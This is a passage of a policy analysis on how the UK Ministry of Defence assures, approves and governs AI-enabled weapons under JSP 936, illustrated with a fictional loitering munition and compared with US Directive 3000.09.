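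This discipline is necessary because testing alone cannot prove that software is safe. The Ministry of Defence's *Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026) explains that software does not wear out like a switch. A bug causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise, but most programs are too complex for anyone to test every combination of conditions, so bugs may remain after testing. The MOD therefore relies on a rigorous development process, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm, and on evaluation by experts independent of the designer.

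Before signing a contract, the supplier and the accountable person should agree which civil software standard to follow and how much safety evidence the supplier will provide. The Ministry of Defence calls these the two most overlooked requirements at that stage, and warns that the evidence is likely to be poor or missing if nobody agrees how much is needed. Buying on a three-month cycle will make these requirements easier to overlook.

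### Where machine learning breaks the chain

Nobody knows how to write "attack tanks but not tractors" as a complete set of instructions, so the supplier trains a classifier instead. Programmers still write the code that trains and runs the classifier, and reviewers can trace that code to its requirements in the usual way. But what the classifier has learned about tanks is spread across its weights, which may number in the millions. A reviewer cannot say which requirement a given weight serves, or which weights to change so that the munition does not attack a tractor under a tarpaulin.

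In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence accepts that machine learning often loses traceability in both directions at the lowest level of requirements. This makes it hard to ensure that the software meets the requirements of the whole system. Under the policy, the project instead shows that the training method and the data requirements together meet the intent of the higher-level requirement.

The training pictures then partly replace written requirements. If the munition must work in snow, the requirements should specify how much of the data will show snow, and someone must check that the pictures match. A separate team verifies the model with separate data, which it should collect independently where possible. For AI components with a major or higher risk, the project should also record why it chose AI over an existing technology.

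These requirements are sensible, but even with perfect data, developers would not know what the classifier had learned. It might recognise tanks by the tracks they leave in mud, which could lead the weapon to attack a tracked excavator. The MOD tells suppliers of ordinary software not to rely on testing alone, but the safety argument for a learned classifier has to rely much more on testing.

### Limits that engineers can still check

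Engineers start with a hazard analysis, which examines how the classifier could cause harm, for instance by mislabelling a vehicle or by giving high confidence when mud covers the lens. JSP 936 requires them to report any new hazards to the engineers responsible for the whole weapon, who may be able to control those hazards outside the classifier.

A simple control is to add ordinary software around the classifier that could stop the munition from arming outside the search area, after ten minutes in the air, or against anything except a stationary or slow-moving vehicle on the ground. Engineers can trace and test each of these rules, though they cannot trace the classifier. The rules give the classifier fewer chances to make a mistake, but they do not make it more accurate. They also depend on other equipment. If the navigation system is jammed, for example, the software may not detect that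 the munition has left the search area.

The project then has to test the weapon across its operational design domain, the conditions in which its AI is designed to work. For the munition, these might include certain types of terrain, a range of heights and daylight without fog. The Ministry of Defence requires tests at the edges of this domain and proof of safe behaviour outside it. If the munition entered fog, it could crash in an empty field. That would be safer than attacking a target it might have misidentified, as long as it could tell an empty field from an occupied one.

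JSP 936 also allows a team to argue that AI is no riskier than the system or human decision it replaces. This could be a fair test, but the result depends on what the team compares the AI with. The munition might seem safe compared with unguided artillery fired at the same area, but unsafe compared with a drone whose operator watches every target on video. The team should have to compare it with what the Army would otherwise use.

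Once the weapon is in service, the MOD must monitor its performance and its surroundings. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* says the Defence AI Centre's new practitioner's handbook treats assurance as a repeating cycle, with "model cards" and "system cards" that record a system's performance, risks and limitations. Keeping these cards up to date will be hard for a munition that destroys itself on impact. Unless it transmits its last pictures or someone reaches the wreckage, the Army may never learn that it hit the wrong target, such as a tractor. Near misses would be even harder to count, though projects must report them to the MOD's munitions incident database.

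### What 3,000 perfect trials can prove

Suppose the supplier claims that the munition attacks the wrong thing on fewer than one mission in 1,000. The 3/*n* rule of thumb suggests that supporting this claim would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. More exactly, if the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls below 5% at 2,995 trials.

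The same calculation works for other claims. The costs below assume that every trial uses up a munition at the invented price of £20,000.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free trials needed (95% confidence) | Cost of munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | about £6 million |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about £60 million |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about £600 million |

One failure during the trials would raise the number of firings needed to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 to about 4,700. A more affordable programme of 30 live firings without a failure would only show that the rate was below about 10%. Even a rate of one in 1,000 would mean ten wrong attacks if the Army used all ten thousand munitions.

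Testers can save money by flying a reusable version of the weapon without a warhead or by showing the classifier stored images. However, stored images do not test whether the camera shakes or the lens freezes. The project team must analyse any such differences between the test and the real weapon.

If the software is retrained, the 3,000 trials apply only to the old version. JSP 936 requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update, partly to catch "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses something it had learned. Strictly, the count of trials should restart from zero, although a supplier might reasonably argue that some earlier results still count if the change was small.

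The threshold for repeating safety certification is vague, as it is for legal reviews. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) makes the same criticism of the US directive on autonomous weapons.

### When the enemy sets the test

The calculation assumes that missions resemble the trials. If 95% of them do, their failure rate might be one in 1,000, as the supplier claims. But if the rate is one in ten for the other 5%, which take place somewhere unfamiliar, the overall rate is about six in 1,000. That is six times the claimed rate, even if the supplier conducted every trial honestly.

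An enemy makes the problem worse by looking for the failures. Suppose it discovers that painting a certain pattern on a bus makes the classifier label the bus as a tank. It could put that pattern on civilian buses to discredit the British or waste their munitions. The 3,000 trials would provide almost no evidence about this risk, because none of them included the pattern, and a trick that works once may work nearly every time. An enemy that had tampered with the training data could do the same with a hidden trigger.

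The MOD requires projects to analyse both kinds of interference. It can also hire people to attack the classifier, which is probably the best way to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. But even if they found none, the MOD would not have a reliable failure rate, because a real enemy might have more time or a captured munition to study.

The certificate should therefore state the conditions that the trials covered, and it should lapse when there is good evidence that those conditions have changed. At present a major change of "environment" can reopen certification, but it is unclear whether new enemy camouflage would count, because the ordnance regulations mostly use the word for things like heat, vibration and radio signals.

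## What extra approvals does the Ministry of Defence require for AI?

Part 1 of JSP 936, the MOD's AI policy of November 2024, requires an ethical risk assessment at the start of every AI project, and the result determines who must approve the project. If the remaining risk is moderate or minor, the organisation running the project can approve it. Major risks go to a department-wide committee, and the highest risks go to the Second Permanent Secretary, a senior civil servant, "or Ministers by exception". These rules apply in addition to the legal review, the safety case and spending approval. None of them requires a minister to decide whether a weapon may choose its own targets.

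### Five principles and no list of forbidden weapons

The policy puts into practice five ethical principles that the MOD adopted in 2022. For the fictional loitering munition, they would mean roughly this:

- **Human-centricity.** The project team must identify everyone the munition could affect, including the people it attacks, and weigh its benefits against its harms.
- **Responsibility.** For each setting in which the Army plans to use the munition, the team must set out where people exercise control and who is accountable.
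- **Understanding.** Operators and commanders must understand the munition well enough to do their jobs, even if nobody can explain a particular decision by the classifier.
- **Bias and harm mitigation.** The team must look for flaws in the data that could cause unintended harm, such as a shortage of tractors in the training pictures.
- **Reliability.** The munition must perform acceptably in the conditions it was designed for, respond safely to unexpected ones and resist interference.

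The Ministry of Defence does not list which systems comply with these principles. It says compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. It accepts that some ideas might be impossible to carry out ethically, but thinks it much more likely that a team could change the system, or the arrangements around it, to make it comply.

A team proposing the munition can therefore assume that some version of it will be acceptable. This approach is sensible for most software, which can be useful or harmful depending on how people build it. For weapons, it means officials mostly discuss the conditions of use. The policy does not require anyone, at any step, to decide whether Britain should have machines that select people as targets.

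### How the risk rating decides who approves

The team must assess the ethical risk at the outset, and again when "material changes to scope or outputs" suggest that the risk has changed. It considers how bad the possible harm is and how likely it is, and combines them in one of five ratings:

| Risk remaining after mitigation | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, or ministers by exception |
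| Major | A defence-level body, such as the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee or the Investment Approvals Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, which can delegate the decision |

A cheap project with a high rating may have to go to the Investment Approvals Committee, or even to ministers, although its cost alone would not require it. This partly makes up for the weakness of financial limits as a safeguard against cheap weapons.

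AI in novel or contentious uses and AI in "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, also merit "special attention". The munition belongs in the second group and probably in both. Under the policy, teams must refer these projects to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the MOD's AI policy team, "where the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership". It is unclear whether that condition applies to every project or whether all AI weapons must be referred regardless of their rating. Either way, the unit only receives a referral, and the rating still determines who approves the weapon.

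The MOD's detailed method for rating risks is in a separate toolkit. *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a set of AI ethics cards made with the MOD's defence laboratory, says the toolkit is part of JSP 936 Part 2 and is not currently available to the general public. Outsiders can therefore see who approves a severe risk, but not how the MOD distinguishes severe risks from moderate ones.

### Rating the loitering munition

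The rating covers residual risk, which the Ministry of Defence defines as the risk that remains if the controls are "in place and working as intended". Using residual risk greatly affects who makes the decision.

Suppose the Army proposes a munition that can search anywhere for six hours. The team estimates that it would attack a civilian vehicle on one mission in 20 and rates the risk as critical, so the proposal goes to the Second Permanent Secretary. The team then limits each search to ten minutes, bans launches near villages and raises the classifier's confidence threshold. It now estimates one wrong attack in 1,000 missions and rates the risk as moderate, so the Army can approve the munition itself.

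These figures are invented, and the toolkit may treat deaths so seriously that no lethal weapon could be rated moderate. But Part 1 of the policy sets no minimum rating for lethal weapons. It also does not specify whether the team should consider the likelihood of harm on one mission or over the weapon's whole service. With a rate of one in 1,000, and assuming that missions are independent, the difference is enormous:

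| Missions flown | Expected wrong attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 | about 63% |
| 10,000 | 10 | more than 99.9% |

An assessor considering a single launch could reasonably call a wrong attack very unlikely. If the Army bought ten thousand munitions and expected to use them all, another assessor could use the same test results to call at least one wrong attack almost certain. The two assessors might then send the decision to different people.

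Assuming that controls work as intended is also optimistic in wartime. The ten-minute limit needs only a clock, but the ban on launches near villages depends on good maps and navigation equipment that an enemy will try to jam. A careful team would include the chance of jamming in its estimate.

Rating residual risk makes sense because almost any missile is extremely dangerous without controls, so rating the original risk would send nearly every AI weapon to the top of the department for approval. It also gives teams a reason to make a weapon safer, if that makes approval easier. But it gives them the same reason to be optimistic about their controls, and the people making the estimate will often want the project to succeed.

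The policy partly guards against this by requiring senior leaders to review the risks, take advice from qualified people and keep evidence of their decisions, so a later inquiry should be able to find out who accepted the estimate. For large projects and those with significant ethical risk, it also recommends, but does not require, an ethics manager and some form of independent ethics assurance. The MOD could go further for any weapon that selects its own targets, using the original risk to determine who decides and the residual risk to determine whether they should approve it. Adding controls could then improve a team's chances of approval without changing who made the decision.

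### Could the munition enter service without a minister's decision?

Under the published policy, a use of AI could be approved without a minister's decision. The Army could approve a moderate risk and a committee could approve a major one. Even a critical risk would normally go to a civil servant, because ministers decide only "by exception" and the policy does not define the exceptions. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on how the policy is working, says it is clear that novel, higher-risk or contentious uses "may" need consideration or sign-off at very senior levels, including by ministers. That wording allows officials to involve a minister but does not require them to.

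No other published rule appears to fill the gap. Military lawyers carry out the legal review, and officials handle safety certification. Ministers approve the most expensive purchases, but the munition might cost too little to need their approval. The Treasury's general rules on public money require its consent for novel or contentious spending of any size. That might cover Britain's first munition of this kind, but probably not its fifth, and the Treasury would mainly be judging the use of public money. Ministers also help set rules of engagement, but these govern how forces use weapons they already have.

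No Act of Parliament requires a minister to approve such a weapon personally. Under the principle from *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the courts usually treat a decision that an official takes on a minister's behalf as the minister's own. The Defence Secretary could therefore be legally responsible for approving a munition without knowing about it.

A breach of JSP 936 would not automatically make a weapon unlawful. Courts can hold a public body to its published policy unless the body has a good reason to depart from it, but they are cautious about interfering in military decisions. JSP 936 would also be hard to enforce because it leaves so much to judgement.

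In practice, officials would probably tell a minister about the first British munition that could find and attack tanks by itself, if only because it would attract press coverage. They would be less likely to mention a software update that gave an existing drone the same ability, so any rule requiring ministers' approval would have to cover updates as well as purchases.

### What a RAISO does

Each defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). By October 2025, 17 organisations had one, including the Army, the Navy, the RAF and Sheffield Forgemasters, a steelmaker that the MOD owns. RAISOs make sure their organisation trains its staff and has suitable processes for governing AI and a clear route for escalating serious concerns. Every AI project must identify its RAISO, and the SRO of a medium- or high-risk project must tell the RAISO about it.

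The Ministry of Defence calls the RAISO's role "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". RAISOs do not develop, test or certify AI systems, and are not responsible for deploying them. The Army's RAISO would therefore have to check that the Army had a sound way of approving the munition, but would not certify it or decide when to launch it. Local teams would manage most of the risks, and the SRO would escalate the more significant ones.

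This description is hard to reconcile with another part of JSP 936, which says that when one organisation transfers an AI system to another, the receiving organisation's RAISO must "understand and accept the risk of using the product". If the equipment agency handed the munition to the Army and it later killed a farmer, the Army's RAISO could argue that their job was only to oversee the process. The project team could reply that the RAISO had accepted the risk. The MOD expects such transfers to increase, so it should decide what accepting the risk means. CSIS proposes that RAISOs should also be responsible for decisions on routine retraining, which would take the role even further from the MOD's description.

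Once a year, the executive board of each organisation must send the Second Permanent Secretary a Statement of AI Ethical Assurance, supported by evidence that an auditor could check. RAISOs prepare and submit these statements. The MOD has published a summary of the findings, but it does not give the number of AI weapons in development, their risk ratings or how often anyone has refused approval. A statement about the whole Army will probably contain little about any one munition, and is more useful for finding out whether the Army knows what AI it has and who is responsible for it.

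### When must the MOD stop using a system?

JSP 936 requires the MOD to stop developing or deploying an AI system whose ethical risks are unacceptable. This applies when significant harm is imminent, when severe harm is occurring or when there is a risk of catastrophe. If a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, the MOD must withdraw it until someone "at the appropriate level" has reviewed it.

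This rule is one of the strongest in the policy, but it does not name who must give the order. A commander could stop launching the munitions in one area while another unit kept using the same software elsewhere. A fault in the classifier would affect every copy of the software, so someone needs the authority to stop the whole Army from using it.

It can also be hard to tell when the munition has exceeded its accepted error rate. Suppose the Army accepted a rate of one wrong attack in 1,000 missions and has now flown 300. Even if the true rate were one in 1,000, there would be about a 26% chance of at least one wrong attack in 300 missions, so a single mistake would be weak evidence of a fault. The chance of two or more would be about 4%, and of three or more about 0.4%.

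The Army could use figures like these to set a limit before the first launch. For instance, it could investigate every wrong attack and automatically suspend the software after two wrong attacks in 300 missions. This would sometimes suspend a sound weapon, but the Army would not have to argue about how many wrong attacks are acceptable while people were dying. The limit would work only if the Army found out what its munitions had hit.

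### AI from allies

Before Britain uses AI or data from another country, the RAISO, with help from delegated staff, must be satisfied that it meets British policy. This includes providing a statement of ethical assurance. The rule is weaker when Britain shares its own AI, as the RAISO "should" be satisfied, as far as possible, that the partner will use it in line with British policy.

The rule on foreign data has mattered more since August, when the Prime Minister signed the agreement to train British military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. If the munition's supplier used pictures from Ukraine, the RAISO's staff would need to find out who had labelled them and whether they included enough civilian vehicles. Ukrainian forces may have collected mostly pictures of things they wanted to attack.

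The Ministry of Defence recognises that partners may share an AI system's output instead of the system itself. An AI-generated target list from the United States would arguably need the same check. British staff could not realistically investigate the software each time a list arrived during a battle, so the RAISO would have to approve its use before the operation. An ally might refuse to reveal enough about the software for the RAISO to do so, and the policy does not explain what Britain should do in that case.

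### Compulsory, with exceptions

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) calls JSP 936 an "ideal end state" in many ways, but it lets teams adapt it and acknowledges that some AI may be unable to meet every requirement. In that case, the team must assess and manage the extra risk, which the MOD calls tailoring. For AI already in use, the MOD only recommends meeting the requirements as far as possible, but the team must still use tailoring where it cannot meet them.

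The requirements might need tailoring for the munition because its performance in use is so hard to monitor. The team could record this as a risk and propose an alternative, such as sending drones to inspect a sample of the targets. That seems a reasonable compromise. But a team could also use tailoring to avoid an expensive requirement, such as a radio link that transmits each munition's last pictures.

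Under the policy, AI "must not be adopted" if problems with assurance create too much risk. But as with most of the policy, someone inside the MOD has to decide what level of risk is too high.

### What happens in practice?

The best public evidence is the Ministry of Defence's October 2025 report, which summarises the first round of RAISO statements. The ministry describes its implementation of responsible AI as "at a formative stage". Most organisations included AI in their strategies to some extent, and more than half had introduced AI ethics guidance and training. A minority reported not yet using AI.

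All the statements identified a shortage of qualified and experienced people, which the MOD considers the most significant problem. Some RAISOs relied on technical experts who helped on top of their main jobs. Organisations also said they urgently needed more consistent contract terms. The MOD accepts that it has more to do to turn its policy into practical guidance for particular uses.

The report is more positive about governance, concluding that the amount of governance "matches the level of AI activity". This is hard to check because the organisations assessed themselves and the MOD has not published their evidence. The report ends with a promise to act on its recommendations, but the published version lists none.

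The Army said in its contribution that governance "should not be overly bureaucratic". This is a fair concern, because a team sorting maintenance records should not have to prepare the same evidence as a team building a weapon. A rating system is supposed to prevent that, but it needs assessors who can recognise the dangerous projects, and the MOD lacks people with that skill.

In June 2026, an independent assessment by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, identified eight areas in which JSP 936 is difficult to apply, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. They include whether the evidence and arguments for a system are adequate, how teams manage that evidence, how people interact with AI, and ethics. Cockburn and Farrow conclude that the policy provides a foundation for governance, but that the MOD needs better methods,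 more guidance and stronger organisations to carry it out.

They reached these conclusions by systematically reviewing the policy's requirements and interpreting what each would involve. This is a good way to find requirements that are vague or hard to prove, but it cannot show how often real projects have struggled with them, or whether a project team has found a good solution that the MOD has not published. Still, their conclusions agree with much of what the RAISOs reported from inside the department.

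The MOD's 2026 handbook for practitioners provides some of the missing guidance. It sets out what evidence teams should collect and when they should refer a problem to the SRO, the RAISO or their wider organisation. According to Whittaker, it also recommends involving business, technical and user groups, so that some of the people testing a system understand how forces will use it. The section on law, ethics and governance is unfinished, but it should eventually be the most useful for a team deciding who must approve a weapon.

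The AI Model Arena, the MOD's testing platform, went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells. It could help buyers reject a poor classifier early, but each project would still need its own trials.

War on the Rocks calls on the government to make testing mandatory and to be more transparent about how it uses military AI. JSP 936 already requires testing, and transparency would help to show whether teams do it. The MOD could publish how many AI weapons are at each risk level, how many projects used tailoring and how many systems it has halted, without revealing how any weapon works.

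### Advice from the ethics panel

The MOD also has an AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which it set up in 2021. Its members come from defence, universities, industry and civil society, and include some critics. The panel helped develop the five principles and has reviewed draft policy and real case studies.

It advises the MOD but does not approve weapons, and JSP 936 does not require project teams to consult it. It had met ten times by October 2025, roughly two or three times a year, which would be too few to examine every AI weapon even if it had the power to do so.

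The panel is better suited to questions that affect many projects. It could examine whether the toolkit sensibly rates a weapon that attacks people, or whether "likelihood" should mean the risk from one mission or from thousands. The MOD could also ask it to study a few completed assessments each year, chosen at random by someone outside the project teams. Members would need security clearance to see the details, but the panel could publish general findings.

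### How the United States reviews autonomous weapons

The United States has a separate senior review for autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Pentagon updated the directive in January 2023 but left its core unchanged (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

Under the 2023 version, the loitering munition would need two extra approvals. Before formal development, it would need approval from the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. Before the armed forces could field it, the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman would have to approve it again, this time with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment.

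The directive exempts some weapons from the review, including supervised systems that defend crewed ships against sudden attacks, as Phalanx does. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

| | United States, 2023 directive | Britain, JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for senior review | The weapon selects and engages targets, and no exemption applies | High ethical risk remains after mitigation |
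| Who approves | Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman | The Second Permanent Secretary, or ministers by exception, for the highest risks |
| Timing | Before formal development and before fielding | After an assessment at the outset, and again after material changes |
| Flexibility | Exemptions and an urgent-need waiver | Judgement about the rating, and tailoring |

The American system is harder for a project team to avoid. A British team could move the decision to someone less senior by lowering its estimate of the risk, whereas an American team would have to change what the weapon did, show that an exemption applied or get a waiver. The under secretaries are also political appointees confirmed by the Senate, which makes them more like British ministers than like the Second Permanent Secretary.

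Britain's policy also has an advantage, because it covers software that recommends targets as well as weapons that attack them. The American directive does not guarantee strict decisions. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is about as vague as Britain's standard. The directive is also only departmental policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

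In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the deadline fell in early September. The 2023 version still seems to be the latest public text.

The new version may keep the senior review, but the Pentagon is preparing for more autonomy. It revised its targeting guidance in April and now envisages systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June order combines faster adoption of AI with a promise to preserve clear lines of accountability.

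Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions should be updated, not replaced. These definitions determine which weapons need senior review, so the Pentagon could send fewer weapons to the same three approvers by narrowing its definition of an autonomous weapon. Britain would face a similar problem if it copied the American system, because it would have to define autonomous weapons, which it has refused to do.

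### A policy due for review

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) promised to review *JSP 936* (2024) at least every two years. The policy's web page gives its publication date as 13 November 2024, so a review was due by mid-November 2026. The MOD does not seem to have published a revision. It may have reviewed the policy and left it unchanged, or the review may be late.

At least some of the names in JSP 936 are out of date, because the MOD has reorganised since it wrote the policy. The policy gives many duties to "Top Level Budget" organisations, an older name for the main parts of the MOD, which now groups its work into four Areas. The 2025 report refers to "component organisations" instead. The Investment Approvals Committee still exists, the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit was part of the Department of State in October 2025, and the Defence AI Centre has continued to publish guidance. In June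 2026 the Chief of the Defence Staff also announced a Rapid AI Delivery Task Force (Ministry of Defence, *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*, 2026). JSP 936 gives the task force no part in approvals because the policy predates it.

The most important uncertainty is whether the Second Permanent Secretary still approves the riskiest AI. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Paul Lincoln*, an undated profile, names Lincoln as the holder of the post since May 2023 and lists safety, science and technology, and relationships with industry among his responsibilities. However, the post is not one of the four in the Quad that now leads the department. If the post has been abolished or its duties have changed, a team with a critical-risk weapon could follow the published policy and still send its proposal to the wrong person.

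## Who authorises an attack, and what is left to decide when the weapon chooses the target?

The Defence Secretary authorises the use of force, and officers down the chain of command approve attacks within the limits that ministers set. Ministers approve some targets themselves. When a weapon chooses its own target, an officer approves only the launch, the area, the time and the type of target. The officer has to make the legal judgements about the target before knowing which vehicle the weapon will hit.

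### From Downing Street to the launcher

The Prime Minister can commit British forces to a conflict under the royal prerogative, a set of old Crown powers that ministers now exercise. The law does not require a vote in Parliament, though a Prime Minister normally acts with the Cabinet's agreement. The Ministry of Defence's *JDP 3-46* (2018), a guide to legal support for operations, describes the steps that follow:

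- The Chief of the Defence Staff turns the political decision into a directive covering the aims, the legal position and the command arrangements.
- The joint commander, who for operations overseas is the Chief of Joint Operations, turns this into a mission directive for a task force.
- The task force commander plans the campaign and gives orders to the land, sea and air commanders, who pass them on to their units.

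The guide is older than the 2025 defence reforms, so some of the posts and headquarters around this chain may have changed.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *The UK Government’s policy on the use of drones for targeted killing* (2015) records evidence from Michael Fallon, then Defence Secretary, that only the Defence Secretary can legally authorise military force, and that not even the Prime Minister can. The authority then passes down the chain of command. This limit on the Prime Minister may not matter much in practice, because a Defence Secretary who refused to carry out the Prime Minister's decision could soon be replaced by one who would.

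### Who may approve which target

Ministers and senior officers delegate authority through two documents. The rules of engagement set the circumstances in which forces may attack, and the Ministry of Defence calls them one of the key means of political control over the use of force. The targeting directive lists approved sets of targets, such as armoured vehicles, and explains how forces may attack them. Together, the documents set out who can approve an attack and how far down the chain of command that person can delegate the power.

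Who approves an attack can depend on the expected harm to civilians. In March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, the Defence Secretary sent the Attorney General a paper that sorted possible targets into categories and suggested who should approve attacks on each. According to the Iraq Inquiry, this depended on whether planners expected low, medium or high civilian casualties. In its 2018 guide, the MOD still tells military lawyers to establish who has authority at each casualty threshold.

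Fallon described two kinds of targeting in the campaign against Islamic State. A building or depot that planners had selected in advance was a "deliberate" target, and the Defence Secretary or another minister had to approve it specifically. The minister could set conditions, including a time limit after which the target needed approval again. Aircrews supporting troops in a battle did "dynamic" targeting, and could attack under the standing rules without asking a minister each time.

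Britain ran one air campaign this way, but this may not be a permanent rule. Ministers could hardly approve every strike on a fuel depot in a large war with Russia.

Below the minister, a target engagement authority decides whether a particular attack may go ahead. For a guided missile, this officer needs to know what the target is, whether the directive covers it, who is nearby and whether the expected harm is within the officer's delegated limit. The officer can approve, delay or refuse the attack, or ask for a different weapon.

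Legal advisers help with these decisions but do not make them. The MOD generally deploys independent legal support with every British target engagement authority. A board that clears planned targets should include a targeting specialist, a lawyer and a policy adviser. The lawyer might question whether a building is still in military use, or whether a smaller bomb would be enough.

Troops in a firefight cannot wait for a board, so the MOD does not require one, or a formal estimate of collateral damage, in combat engagements. The attackers must still verify the target and minimise harm to civilians. The fictional loitering munition could easily fall under this exception. An Army unit that spotted a column of tanks might launch it much as it would fire artillery, under a target set that a minister had approved months earlier.

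### What the public cannot read

The main policies on targeting (JSP 900) and rules of engagement (JSP 398) are available only with redactions. The Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom of information law, upheld the redactions to a recent edition of JSP 900 in *Ministry of Defence* (2023) and to JSP 398 in *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2025).

The MOD has withheld parts of the 2015 targeting policy, despite a campaigner's long attempt to obtain them. In *Ceri Gibbons v The Information Commissioner & Anor* (2024), an MOD witness told the First-tier Tribunal that the withheld passages described tactics, British targeting capabilities and templates for targeting directives. Some came from American material that the United States had asked Britain to withhold. The witness said that the MOD had released the key principles and that the withheld passages contained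 no exceptions to them. The tribunal dismissed the campaigner's appeal.

No published document seems to give the current casualty thresholds, or the lowest rank allowed to launch a weapon that selects its own targets. An enemy could use details of British tactics, but the MOD could publish the rank without helping an enemy much.

### The strike on Reyaad Khan

On 21 August 2015 an RAF drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in a vehicle near Raqqa, Syria. Two other people in the vehicle died. Britain was not yet taking part in the military campaign in Syria, and the government justified the strike as self-defence against attacks that Khan was planning.

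Fallon told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the Prime Minister and the most senior members of the National Security Council had approved the operation, with advice from the Attorney General. He said he had then personally authorised it, but would not say when, or who had attended the meeting.

The committee repeatedly asked who had judged the risk to civilians at the moment of the strike. Fallon said the minister had to be satisfied that the attack was proportionate and set the limits, while people in theatre chose the precise time. If they thought they might exceed those limits, they had to pull back or seek advice. Fallon called it "pretty well right" when Lord Woolf, a former Lord Chief Justice, suggested that a minister approves a strike on the facts presented, and that the decision comes back to the minister if those facts change significantly.

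That arrangement depends on someone noticing the change. A drone crew can watch a vehicle on video and call off the attack if a child walks up to it. If the loitering munition has no video link, the minister or officer can set the same limit on civilian harm, but nobody is watching to see whether the attack is about to exceed it.

The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament later had trouble checking even this closely supervised strike. Its report, *UK Lethal Drone Strikes in Syria* (2017), drew on 25 intelligence reports and two formal assessments, and accepted that Khan posed a serious threat. But the government refused to give the committee officials' advice to ministers, or material on targeting procedures and possible collateral damage.

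The committee also found an unexplained change in the intelligence. In March 2015 analysts thought that killing Khan without also killing a close associate would not significantly disrupt the plots. By July they no longer mentioned the associate and expected Khan's death to reduce the number of people being encouraged to carry out attacks. The committee could not tell how ministers had weighed this, because it never saw the advice.

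In Khan's case there was at least a file on a named person, but there would be no file on the vehicle the loitering munition hit. An inquiry would need the launch order, the reconnaissance, the software version, the confidence threshold and any final camera pictures the munition had sent back.

### Approving a type instead of a target

People chose the places that the RAF attacked in Yemen in 2025 and in Syria in 2026. The day after the attack on a drone factory in Yemen, the Defence Secretary told MPs which cluster of buildings the RAF had struck (Hansard, *UK Airstrike*, 2025). On 3 January 2026, RAF Typhoons bombed the access tunnels of an underground Islamic State facility in Syria. The Ministry of Defence said that analysts had identified the facility beforehand and that no civilians lived in the area around it.

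With the loitering munition, they choose a description and leave the software to find something that fits:

| | Guided missile | Loitering munition without a video link |
|---|---|---|
| What the officer approves | This vehicle, at this place | Tanks, within two square kilometres, for ten minutes |
| Who identifies the vehicle | A person, with help from sensors | The classifier |
| When a person can last stop the attack | Just before firing, or later if the missile allows it | At launch, unless a recall signal works |

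The officer could record the search area itself as the target. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, includes areas in its definition of a target. But Additional Protocol I forbids bombardment that treats several separate military objectives in a town as one, so the officer would still need to consider what is in the area.

**Distinction** is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. An officer can decide before launch that enemy tanks are lawful targets, but whether a particular object is an enemy tank has to be determined when the munition finds it. A classifier that recognises tanks accurately may still not detect that allied troops captured one that morning, or that a tank's crew are surrendering beside it. The officer can reduce these risks by keeping the munition away from friendly armour and from places where enemy troops are likely to surrender.

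**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The officer can estimate the value of destroying a tank and how far fragments from the warhead will fly, but it is harder to know whether a bus will be next to the tank when the munition finds it. The value of destroying the tank can also change, because a tank about to break through a defensive line matters more than one that has run out of fuel.

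The officer could assume the worst before launch. If the attack would still be proportionate with a family car beside every tank, the officer may not need to know whether a car is there. This would allow some attacks in open country and rule out most in towns. Engineers could also make the munition turn away if it detected people within 50 metres. That would help, but the camera cannot detect people inside a house, and the software would only apply a limit that a person had judged to be proportionate.

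The commander's judgement also depends on what counts as one attack. If launching 20 munitions together is a single attack, the commander has to weigh all the harm the munitions might do. If every dive is a separate attack, each needs its own judgement, and no person is in a position to make it. The first reading is easier to apply to this weapon, but it could let a commander offset a badly disproportionate strike against 19 useful ones. A sensible rule would require the commander to consider both the total harm and the worst single strike that could reasonably happen.

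Precautions include doing everything feasible to check that a target is military, choosing weapons that reduce harm to civilians, and cancelling an attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. Britain understands "feasible" to mean what is practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. Checking the search area beforehand is clearly possible. Cancelling is difficult if nobody can see what the munition's sensors detect, because a mistake may not become apparent until after the attack.

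A commander might argue that there is no duty to cancel an attack without new information. That argument is weak if the commander chose a version of the weapon without a video link when the Army had one with a working link, and stronger if the enemy was jamming every link and the alternative was unguided artillery.
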